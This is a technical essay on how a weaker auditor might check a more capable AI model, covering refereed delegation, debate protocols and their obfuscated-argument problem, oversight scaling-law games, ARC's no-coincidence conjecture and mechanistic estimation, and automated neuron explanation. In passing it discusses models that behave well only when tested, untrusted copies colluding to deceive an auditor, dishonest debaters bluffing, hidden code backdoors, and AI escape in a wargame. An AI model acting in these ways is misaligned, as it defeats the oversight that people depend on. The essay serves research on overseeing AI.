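Two provers can settle disputes about that arithmetic cheaply. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, showed how a weak client can give a computation to several servers and get the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. Suppose two models report different outputs for the same forward pass, which is one run of a network on one input. The pass takes about a trillion operations, too many for the auditor to repeat. The auditor can proceed as follows:

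1. Both models run the network. For any point in the run, each can supply a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the numbers in memory.
2. The auditor asks for the fingerprints at the halfway point. If they match, the models first disagree somewhere in the second half. If not, they already disagree in the first half.
3. The auditor halves the disputed part again and again. Since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, roughly 40 halvings leave a single operation.
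4. The models now agree on the numbers that go into this operation but not on what comes out. They reveal the numbers, which must match the agreed fingerprint, and the auditor does the operation. If one model says that 0.5 × 3 is 1.5 and the other says 1.6, the auditor knows which one to reject.

*opML* (2024) uses this procedure for machine-learning programs, with a program on a blockchain as the referee. The method also works with more than two parties: each dispute eliminates at least one of them, so ten parties need at most ten disputes (*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, 2022). The honest party mainly has to run the network, which takes far less work than producing the cryptographic proofs a single prover would need. The honest party can also be much less capable than the liar.

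Rounding can make two honest parties disagree, because different hardware may add the same numbers in different orders. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s together first, then adding 1,000, gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Verde* (2025), which applies refereed delegation to both training and running networks, avoids this by using operations that give the same result on every machine.

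The halving procedure can settle what the network computed, because everyone agrees on how to divide a forward pass into steps and how to check each one. There is no agreed way to divide up a claim about what the computation means, such as the claim that part of the network detects when someone is testing the network, so the procedure can't settle it. The debaters have to choose the subclaims, and people have to judge them. White-box access still helps, because the auditor can confirm any activation that a debater cites. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal.

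### A thousand steps, one of them false

Suppose a model gives a 1,000-step argument that a network is safe, and one step is false. Its opponent knows the conclusion is wrong, but neither model can tell which step is false. A judge who checks one step at random finds the false step 0.1% of the time, and would have to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this an obfuscated argument.

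They ran into the problem in experiments where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often produce such an argument by repeatedly choosing a relevant subclaim that had about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer was wrong. The debater didn't need to know which subclaims were false. If the debater were a model, reading its activations might therefore reveal that it was bluffing but couldn't reveal where the error was.

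Christiano's reply to Wentworth relied on correct objections being easy to confirm. Here the honest side is right to object, but it can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. The judge would find every checked step true in the sound argument and almost every checked step true in the unsound one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a challenge number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but a dishonest debater could still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. An opponent who could reliably say which claim is false for any X could use those answers to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime.

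A claim that a network lacks something can be split the same way. For the network with 40 binary inputs, a model could claim that no bad combination starts with 0 and none starts with 1, then keep splitting. An opponent who knows the bad combination can pick the false half in each of 40 rounds, or just run the network on that combination. An opponent who only knows that one exists has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of guessing right every time. Debate can give a weak auditor the benefit of what the debaters find, but the debaters have to find it by other means.

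Barnes and Christiano conclude that, if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. They attribute this partly to experts' reliance on concepts and intuitions built up through experience. The only argument a layperson could follow might be very long and look nothing like the expert's own reasoning. A model that had learned to recognise deception in activations could have the same difficulty convincing a weaker auditor, even if it was right.

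Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring the full argument in writing, so that the honest side can check every step. But this gives up the main advantage of a short debate, which is not having to write out the full argument.

### Answering with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the honest opponent find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question that a person can judge. If Alice named the direction correctly, her reward depends on how far off Bob was, or how much his estimates changed between rounds.

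Suppose Alice divides her 1,000 steps into ten groups of 100, then each group into ten parts of 10, then each part into single steps. Bob knows that exactly one step is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. He says the false step is equally likely to be in any of the ten groups, so each group has a 90% chance of being sound, even though the whole argument has no chance of being sound. Whichever group Alice picks, Bob gives each of its ten parts a 99% chance, and in the next round he gives each step a 99.9% chance. The step they end on is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.001 and Alice gains very little.

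Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low without using much more computing power than she does. An honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before her claim failed, so ρ is 4.

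When all ten subclaims have to be true, ρ is 10. Getting a useful training signal for the debaters takes about ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10. At 1,000, debate is no better than checking steps at random. A protocol set up for more stable arguments than Alice's can reject hers even when every step is true. A claim that a network lacks something is likely to have this problem, because "no part of this network is harmful" is false if a single part is harmful.

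There are other obstacles to using the protocol in an audit. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, and with ten subclaims one factor in the formula is 2^30, or about a billion. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing the strategy needs the true answers, which may take exponential time to find, so training would have to find the strategy another way. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, so it gives less assurance about any one network.

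### Picking the better of two models

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses two competing provers to help a learner choose between two models. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding the true answer for an input requires an expensive laboratory experiment. If the models disagree on only one input in a million, random tests will almost always fall on inputs where they agree. The provers therefore help the learner draw a random sample of the inputs where the models differ, and one dishonest prover can't bias the sample. Each prover then reports what it claims are the true answers for the sample. If the reports conflict, the learner runs one experiment on a disputed input and uses the reports of whichever prover was right.

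In the basic version, the chosen model's error rate is, with high probability, at most 1 + ε times the better model's. If ε is 10% and the better model makes 100 errors per million inputs, the chosen one makes at most 110. The learner looks up the correct answer for only one input, and the amount of communication grows with 1/ε² and a fixed power of the input's length. With a single prover, a comparable guarantee would require looking up the correct answer for almost every input. For more general measures of error and other distributions of inputs, the factor is 3 + ε instead of 1 + ε.

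The provers do most of the computation and may need exponential time to find the rare disagreements. Canetti and colleagues show that this can't be avoided in general, even if everyone has white-box access to the models, unless problems such as 3-SAT can be solved quickly. The provers' work becomes manageable if the learner can accept a small fixed error.

The method identifies which model is better by a chosen measure, but both could still be unsafe. An auditor might also apply it to two rival explanations of a network, treating each as a model that predicts the network's outputs. The network's actual outputs would then serve as the true answers.

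### Equal ability and one honest side

Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to lie in ways the other can't refute. Their solution is to use two copies of the same model. In an audit, that would mean asking a copy of an untrusted model to expose the original, and the two might cooperate to deceive the auditor. An older model that the developer trusts would have less reason to cooperate, but it would be weaker than the model it was debating. That gap could matter a great deal in a dispute about what the model's internals mean, though it matters little in refereed delegation, where the honest side only has to run the network.

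Chen and colleagues consider it especially doubtful that one side will be truthful. Debate is supposed to make honesty the winning strategy, but this only works if lies are harder to defend than truths. Irving and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits by revealing six pixels to a weak classifier, which was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels. The honest side won 88.9% of debates when the liar had to commit to one digit in advance, and 74.4% when it didn't. The rules allowed the programs to reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest side couldn't show that a 5 wasn't an 8 by revealing black where an 8 would have a line.

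The judge's understanding matters too. A person who has never studied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, can sometimes check by logic alone that one statement about "left adjoints" follows from others. Irving and colleagues expect more trouble with concepts that people use but can't define precisely. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's activations, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. This assumes that a model can read the activations of an equally capable model, and the weaker judge would still need a convincing argument about what the activations mean. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even truthful debaters could pursue hidden aims through what they choose to disclose.

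### Success rates at a 400-point gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated general ability with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. They then fitted curves for how skill at each game changes with general ability, and used these to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap:

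| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | judges which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | finds the hidden killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spots a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stops an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Where it helps, the estimates also allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check must succeed, so three checks that each succeed 90% of the time give 73% overall. Success generally falls further as the capability gap widens.

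The 400-point figures are extrapolations, since the models ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no pair was more than 274 points apart. All the models date from early 2025 or before. Within that range, stronger judges did better on most sets of debate questions, while stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

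The overseers read messages, debate transcripts or source code, and none had access to another model's weights or activations. The results therefore measure how well a weaker model can judge a stronger one's words and programs, not how well it could read the stronger model's internals.

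## Do short explanations of trained networks exist, and what do they cost to find?

To prove or argue that a network never misbehaves, a model first needs a reason why that is true. The network's structure might rule misbehaviour out, for example if every path from an input to an output passes through a weight of zero. Nobody knows whether a short reason always exists, or whether anyone could find it in a network with billions of parameters. The most precise version of the hopeful answer comes from the Alignment Research Center, whose researchers conjecture that very surprising facts about a computation always have short explanations. They also think a program could collect a network's explanation while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself.

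### Circuits that avoid five zeros

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians believe statements they can't prove. Most of them believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. If the digit 3 turned out to make up 11%, they would expect there to be an explanation. Gowers's general principle is that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this principle into an exact conjecture about circuits of logic gates.

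The circuits are built from reversible gates, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. An ordinary AND gate isn't reversible, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate, which is reversible, has three inputs and three outputs. It flips the third bit if the first two are both 1 and otherwise changes nothing, so running it twice restores the original bits. Since every gate can be run backwards, the whole circuit can too. Different inputs therefore always give different outputs, and the circuit reshuffles the possible strings of bits.

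Take a reversible circuit C on 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n = 5, the circuit has 15 bits, and 2^10 = 1,024 of its possible inputs end in five zeros. If the circuit shuffled the strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that also ends in five zeros, so about 32 of them would do so. The chance that none does is roughly

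(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 5 this is e^(−32), or about 1 in 10^14. For n = 10 it is about 1 in 10^445.

Some circuits have the property anyway. The simplest example puts a NOT gate on every bit, so an input ending in five zeros always gives an output ending in five ones. For large n, it's hard to see how a circuit could have the property without some structure like this. At the size the Center suggests, a circuit with n = 20 has 8,000 gates, and there are fewer than 2^300,000 such circuits. If each could have the property only by luck, with a chance of about 1 in 2^1,500,000, almost certainly none would have it.

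The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a checking program V that meets three conditions:

1. V receives a reversible circuit C and a string of advice, π, and runs in polynomial time.
2. For every circuit C with the property P, some π makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C.
3. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation. For the circuit made of NOT gates, the advice could point to the gates on the last n bits. The second condition requires an explanation for every circuit with the property, whatever structure is responsible, and the third prevents V from accepting everything.

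### From 99% to 100%

V is more lenient than a program that checks certificates, because it may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose n = 5 and a circuit leaves the first five bits alone while shuffling the other ten with no visible pattern. Only 32 cases matter, each with a 1 in 32 chance of a match, so about 36% of such circuits have the property. V has to accept all of these. But the only structure the advice can contain is that the first five bits don't matter, which is equally true of the other 64%, so V will accept many of those too. V's approval is therefore weaker than a proof, because it shows only that the property is plausible given the circuit's structure.

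The conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property. The advice would then be a true certificate for an absence claim. The Center describes this change as moving from 99% to 100%. The sensible reading is that the 100% covers only circuits without the property, because otherwise V could not accept any circuit.

Short certificates for this one property would give short certificates for everything in coNP, as this construction shows. Given any ordinary circuit D that reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. It always leaves x and y unchanged. It also leaves z unchanged if D(x) = 1, but flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. This is reversible because x comes out unchanged, so D(x) can be recomputed to determine whether to flip z back. If z starts as all zeros, the output ends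 in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. So the new circuit has the property P exactly when D never outputs 1, meaning D is unsatisfiable. (The Center's footnote on this construction has "satisfiable" by mistake.) Short certificates for P would therefore certify the unsatisfiability of any unsatisfiable circuit, and every problem in coNP reduces to circuit unsatisfiability. Conversely, if NP = coNP, short certificates for P exist, because P is itself an absence claim of the kind coNP covers.

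Most researchers doubt that NP = coNP. The Center's conjecture is much weaker and could be true even if they are right.

The connection also makes the conjecture hard to refute. If NP = coNP, a suitable V exists, because random circuits almost never have the property. Disproving the conjecture would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP, which would prove P ≠ NP. Someone could still refute the conjecture by assuming P ≠ NP or something stronger. A proof may also be impossible. The Center thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could completely rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

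### Scrambled circuits and other objections

A deliberately scrambled circuit is a natural place to look for a counterexample. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes a method called local mixing, which makes a circuit reversible, adds junk gates, and then repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different gates that do the same thing. The aim is to hide the circuit's logic completely without changing what it computes. Buterin considers it a risky bet because many similar schemes have failed.

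Suppose this method works and someone uses it to scramble the circuit made of NOT gates. The scrambled circuit still has the property P, and the list of replacements explains why. V could check that each replacement preserves what a few gates compute, and undo them one by one until the NOT gates reappear. If the scrambling took a reasonable number of steps, the list is short enough to count as a short explanation. Whoever scrambled the circuit has the list, but others may have no practical way to recover it. This kind of scrambling is therefore not a counterexample, but it shows that an explanation can exist and still be useless to an auditor who can't find it.

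Another objection is that the conjecture might be true for an unsatisfying reason. The Center's first version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. Its researchers dropped that version partly because V could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. That trick fails for the current version because random sampling takes about 2^n tries to find an input that violates P. The researchers accept that a cleverer trick might still exist, and they think the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one.

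The third condition also gives an auditor little protection, because it limits V's mistakes on random circuits, which developers don't deploy. Someone could design a network with the structure that V looks for and one harmful exception, and training could conceivably produce such a network by accident. A commenter on the post suggested a conjecture about transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) that predict text unusually well, which would be more relevant to real networks. But anyone can estimate a model's average prediction performance by sampling, so an explanation of why that average is good need not reveal anything about rare failures.

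The Center's case rests mainly on the intuition behind Gowers's principle. Its researchers report that some people they have talked to share this intuition and others don't. Complexity theorists' intuition has recently been wrong about another question. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, reports that AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dated from 1999, and lists results that researchers had built on it. The refutation doesn't bear directly on the no-coincidence conjecture, but it is a reason not to be very confident that the conjecture is true or that it is false.

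### Three one-in-a-million events

If explanations exist, an auditor could use them to estimate how often a model does something catastrophic, as the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the auditor can tell from the model's internals that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18). Measuring that by running the model would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about a million runs per condition, or 3 million in all.

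The auditor can use so few runs only by knowing that the three conditions are independent. If a hidden mechanism made all three hold together on one input in a trillion, the true chance would be about a million times higher than the estimate, and 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal it. So the auditor has to learn from the network's structure whether the conditions are independent.

The Center calls an estimate mechanistic if it deduces a network's behaviour from the network's structure instead of inferring it from sampled runs. The term has no formal definition yet, but Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible input combinations. Suppose a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average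 output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 combinations tested. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because the structural analysis provides no reason to extend the result to other combinations. If the network does always output 1, the Center expects that a short explanation exists, and an estimator given that explanation could estimate 1.

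This seemingly perverse way of treating evidence fits the problem of a model that behaves well whenever someone might be testing it. Such a model would look safe no matter how many tests a sampler ran.

An auditor can estimate a network's average output by running it on N random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate with about the same amount of computing, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be at most about as long as the list of the network's parameters.

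An explanation could cheat by simply stating the average. The Center therefore gives the network a second input, c, which chance picks after someone has written the explanation. The estimator must then satisfy

mean over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ (1/N) × mean over c of the variance.

The same explanation now has to help with a huge number of different questions, too many for it to list all the answers.

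The Center's argument for the principle again relies on there being no coincidences. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits looks as though it should output 1 half the time, but does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must be causing it. Perhaps two parts of the circuit use the same input. In the formula "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", a naive calculation treats the two brackets as independent and gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the true figure is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both. The explanation could then be that the two parts share an input. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation could then be that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator could try all 1,024 combinations.

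If the estimator had time for only 512 of those combinations, it would do only slightly better than a sampler, which is why the principle is only that an estimator can match a sampler. The Center hopes that an estimator good enough to match a sampler in every case would do much better than one on trained networks, which have far more structure to exploit.

### Collecting the explanation during training

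The principle guarantees only that an explanation exists. The Center's "train and explain" version adds that somebody can find it. Under this version, every training procedure T has an explaining procedure E that takes at most a constant factor longer than T. E has access to all of T's random choices and builds the explanation as T trains the network. If E takes as long as T, explaining a network doubles the total time needed to produce it, which the Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

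Whoever made RSA-896 multiplied two primes, so they knew its factors without having to search for them. Likewise, whoever scrambles a circuit already has the list of replacements. Access to training might matter so much for the same reason. If training adds structure to a network a little at a time, a program that monitors each step might record structure that nobody could extract from the finished weights.

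But people who multiply two primes know what they are doing, whereas training only adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the score. A complete log of the adjustments is easy to keep, but it isn't yet an explanation. The Center has suggested looking for a compressed description of the weights, on the theory that any structure worth explaining would also make them compressible. It has since said that this doesn't quite work as stated, for instance if a network begins by scrambling its own weights in a way that is hard to reverse.

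The explanation also comes without proof. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps the one whose average output is most extreme. An explaining procedure that follows the training can record that this network's average is unusually extreme, but it has no short way to prove it, so the estimator has to use the claim without verifying it. If the estimator must verify everything it uses, the Center multiplies its allowed time by the number of parameters.

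A rough calculation explains this factor. With k yes-or-no parameters, there are 2^k possible networks. If they all behave like random functions, the most extreme one has a squared deviation about k times the usual size. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so the estimator needs about k times as many runs to offset this larger deviation. For a network with a billion parameters, matching the accuracy of 10,000 sampled runs would take as much computing as 10 trillion runs. The Center doesn't expect this to be feasible.

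Developers who build their own explanations can avoid this work because they can trust their own explaining procedure, but an outside auditor who receives the weights and an explanation from an untrusted developer can't rely on that trust. The explaining procedure would be an ordinary program, though, so the auditor might only need evidence that the developer ran it faithfully during training. A full cryptographic proof might multiply the work by 1,000, far less than a factor of a billion. If two parties both ran the procedure, an auditor could settle any disagreement by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the computation, a method that already works for training runs. Either method would show that the developer followed the procedure, but the auditor would still need some reason to think the procedure produces good explanations.

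### An auditor that doesn't understand the model

If the plan worked, the auditor's main tool would be a program that takes in the weights, the explanation and a description of the likely inputs, and returns a number. Neither the program nor the person running it would need the subject model's knowledge. The Center expects explanations could be as large as the networks they describe and just as incomprehensible to people. Its researchers don't think it is safe to assume that people could understand the structures that matter for safety.

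As models improved, an auditor would then need more and more computing power but no more capability. It would also need access to the training process, which Casper and colleagues' white-box access doesn't include. This approach is the most direct challenge to the view that only a comparably capable auditor can read a model's internals. It avoids the problem of missing concepts because it doesn't translate the model's computation into anyone's concepts.

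The auditor's capability still matters in defining a catastrophe. The estimate is of how often a detector, which might be a team of weaker AI models, would flag the model's outputs. A smarter model could find harmful outputs that the detector misses. The Center proposes explaining why the detector normally stays silent during training, then flagging any input where it stays silent for a different reason. In the vault example, the camera normally shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If it shows the diamond because someone tampered with the picture, the explanation no longer fits, even though the picture is the same. This requires a detector good enough that only deliberate deception could fool it, so the auditor would need at least that much capability.

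Winer lists other gaps. Estimators so far work with inputs that have a simple mathematical description, such as random bits, but the requests people send to a chatbot can be described only by a large collection of examples. There are also dangerous inputs that no one can write down. For example, a model might behave catastrophically only if it is given the factors of RSA-2048, and the Center would like to train this behavior out of the model without anyone having to factor the number.

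### Proofs that add up the worst cases

Before the Center turned to competing with samplers, other researchers had tried to use explanations to shorten full proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by trying them all. To get proofs that took less work, Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, used them on models from 151 separate training runs, and compared each proof's length with the accuracy it guaranteed.

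Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the model worked, and a more faithful understanding gave stronger guarantees. This supports the idea that the value of an explanation of a trained network can be measured exactly. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that fitted no pattern, because a proof has to allow for the worst case for every leftover term, and these worst cases add up. For example, if a network has 10,000 leftover terms of size 0.01, a proof must allow for all of them pushing in the same direction, which gives a total of 100. If their signs are independent, the total will usually be around 1. A mechanistic estimate can assume independence unless the explanation gives a reason not to, so it can avoid much of this overestimate, but it is not guaranteed to be correct.

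### Networks that have learned nothing

The Center's strongest result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs from its weights. Instead of running the network on actual inputs, the method starts with a statistical description of them and works out how it changes at each layer, tracking averages, variances and some correlations among several neurons at once.

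The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. For a fixed number of layers, the factor saved grows in proportion to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same accuracy. However, it often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers hadn't optimised the code.

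The method did even better on rare events. A million sampled runs are too few to estimate a one-in-100-million chance, but the method sometimes estimated such chances to within 30% with a similar amount of arithmetic. For an auditor worried about rare failures, this matters more than a better estimate of the average.

These networks had no learned structure to explain, and neither do the other problems on which the Center has tested its methods against sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for several of those problems, including estimating how many settings of the variables satisfy a random 3-SAT puzzle. These results show that deduction can beat sampling when there is no learned structure, but not whether trained networks have short explanations.

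Training creates particular correlations among many neurons. The current method would leave these out, and the explanation would have to specify which ones to track. The Center compares the task to a proof by induction, where random networks are the base case and each training step would update the explanation. By the end of 2025 it had partial results for a network with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the final weights. Some earlier evidence comes from trained models. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by the Center's Jacob Hilton, reports that white-box methods beat naive sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs.

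After N sampled runs, the squared error is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The Center's researchers had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better than sampling, so that the corresponding sum would stay finite. On December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample refutes one form of the conjecture and makes the main form very likely false.

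The matching sampling principle could still be true, because it requires only that an estimator match sampling, but the researchers consider the result slight evidence against it. They had hoped to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with the stronger conjecture, since AI systems are much better at pursuing a formal target. Without a definition, people still have to judge whether a proposed estimator derives its estimate from the network's structure. The work took about a person-year, and the researchers now think it was a mistake to spend so long on a formal problem that AI was likely to solve soon.

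### A contest that sampling led

Networks with random weights remain difficult if they have many layers. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledged that the Center's methods break down as depth grows, and invited the public to improve on them. Contestants write a program that receives a random network's weights and a fixed computing budget, and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, compares these estimates with averages from a very large number of runs of the network. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but the Center strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely.

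Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and sampling did better than the Center had hoped. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the alternatives add a small error to the estimated averages at each layer, and that these errors build up over 32 layers because nothing damps them. Tracking correlations among three neurons at a time brought a 46-fold gain at four layers but only 1.3-fold at 32.

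Deduction still helped when combined with sampling. One team calculated the average activations at the sixth layer from the weights, measured how far the averages in its random sample differed from them, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. This cut the variance by a factor of 2.39. The survey can't explain the top scores on the public leaderboard because those teams had published nothing about their methods.

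For Phase 2, the organisers switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to make methods like the Center's more competitive. At least one team then built its entry on the Center's method. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026, and the organisers plan to report the final rankings and the methods behind them. If a deductive method won Phase 2, that would be real progress on wide networks, but it wouldn't overturn the Phase 1 result, since the organisers changed the networks partly because sampling had done so well on deeper ones.

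### Ten parameters, 32 parameters, 432 parameters

Small trained networks provide a more direct test of whether anyone can find explanations. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The Center counts an explanation as complete if it leaves little to coincidence. It measures coincidence in bits, with one bit for each check that had an even chance of coming out either way. The total should not exceed the number of bits of selection that training put into the network.

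The smallest network in its case study has ten parameters, reads two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. The possible inputs divide into six regions, and the output follows a different simple formula in each. Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters took 14 bits, and checking which of two coefficients was larger in four of the regions took another 4. In the other two regions, the coefficients have to be equal to within about one part in 2^11, which adds 22 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about what training had to get right. The explanation also gives the error rate with a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

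Checking regions one by one quickly becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 parameters and three input numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, roughly matching the efficiency of sampling. They believe they more or less understand the network.

The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others compute similar maximums with a different number left out. This helps because the second-largest number in a list becomes the largest when the maximum is removed. The researchers used this idea to design a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they could use it to account for only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most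 of the other 11 have dense connections, and the small errors in each approximation become more serious as the neurons get more complicated.

Running this network on 450 random lists measures its accuracy to within about one percentage point. The Center has posed an open challenge to estimate the accuracy equally well by deduction, using the same amount of computing, and would consider success on most of its larger models a major research breakthrough. The people who failed to explain this network are far more capable than it is, and any of them could find the second-largest of ten numbers in seconds. They also had complete access to its weights, and the whole network would fit on a page. The difficulty of explaining it therefore didn't come from a capability gap.

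## Can a less capable model read a more capable model's activations?

People can easily outperform the 432-parameter network that they failed to explain, so being more capable than a network isn't enough to understand it, though it might still be necessary. Researchers have looked into this by having language models describe each other's activations and varying which model does the describing. The explainer only has to describe what information some activations carry, whereas the Alignment Research Center asks for an account of everything the network computes.

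### 307,200 neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2. They scored each description by simulation:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each word and writes a short description, such as "names of cities".
2. A language model acting as a simulator reads only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word.
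3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose the text is "Flights from Tokyo to Paris resumed Monday" and the neuron's activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0 and 0. A simulator given the description "names of cities" might predict 10 for Tokyo and Paris and 0 for the other words, which gives a correlation of 0.99 with the real activations. If the description were "capitalised words", it would also predict 10 for Flights and Monday, and the correlation would drop to 0.54.

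Scoring a description this way is much easier than writing a good one. But the score only tests whether the description captures what activates the neuron, not what the network does with that activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might help to capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences, and the description "full stops" would score equally well either way.

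More capable models wrote descriptions that scored higher on average, but even GPT-4 did worse than people. Most descriptions scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons, or roughly 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8. The method also worked poorly on larger subject models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2, so a weak explainer can't be the reason the scores fell. These results therefore don't show that explainers have to become more capable as subject models grow. OpenAI also raised the scores without changing the explainer, by changing the activation function of the subject model's neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no explainer can write a short description that fits them well.

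Later researchers therefore often described sparse autoencoder features, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do. They also began to train the explainer for the task and to feed it activations directly instead of the texts that produced them.

### Asking a copy about a secret word

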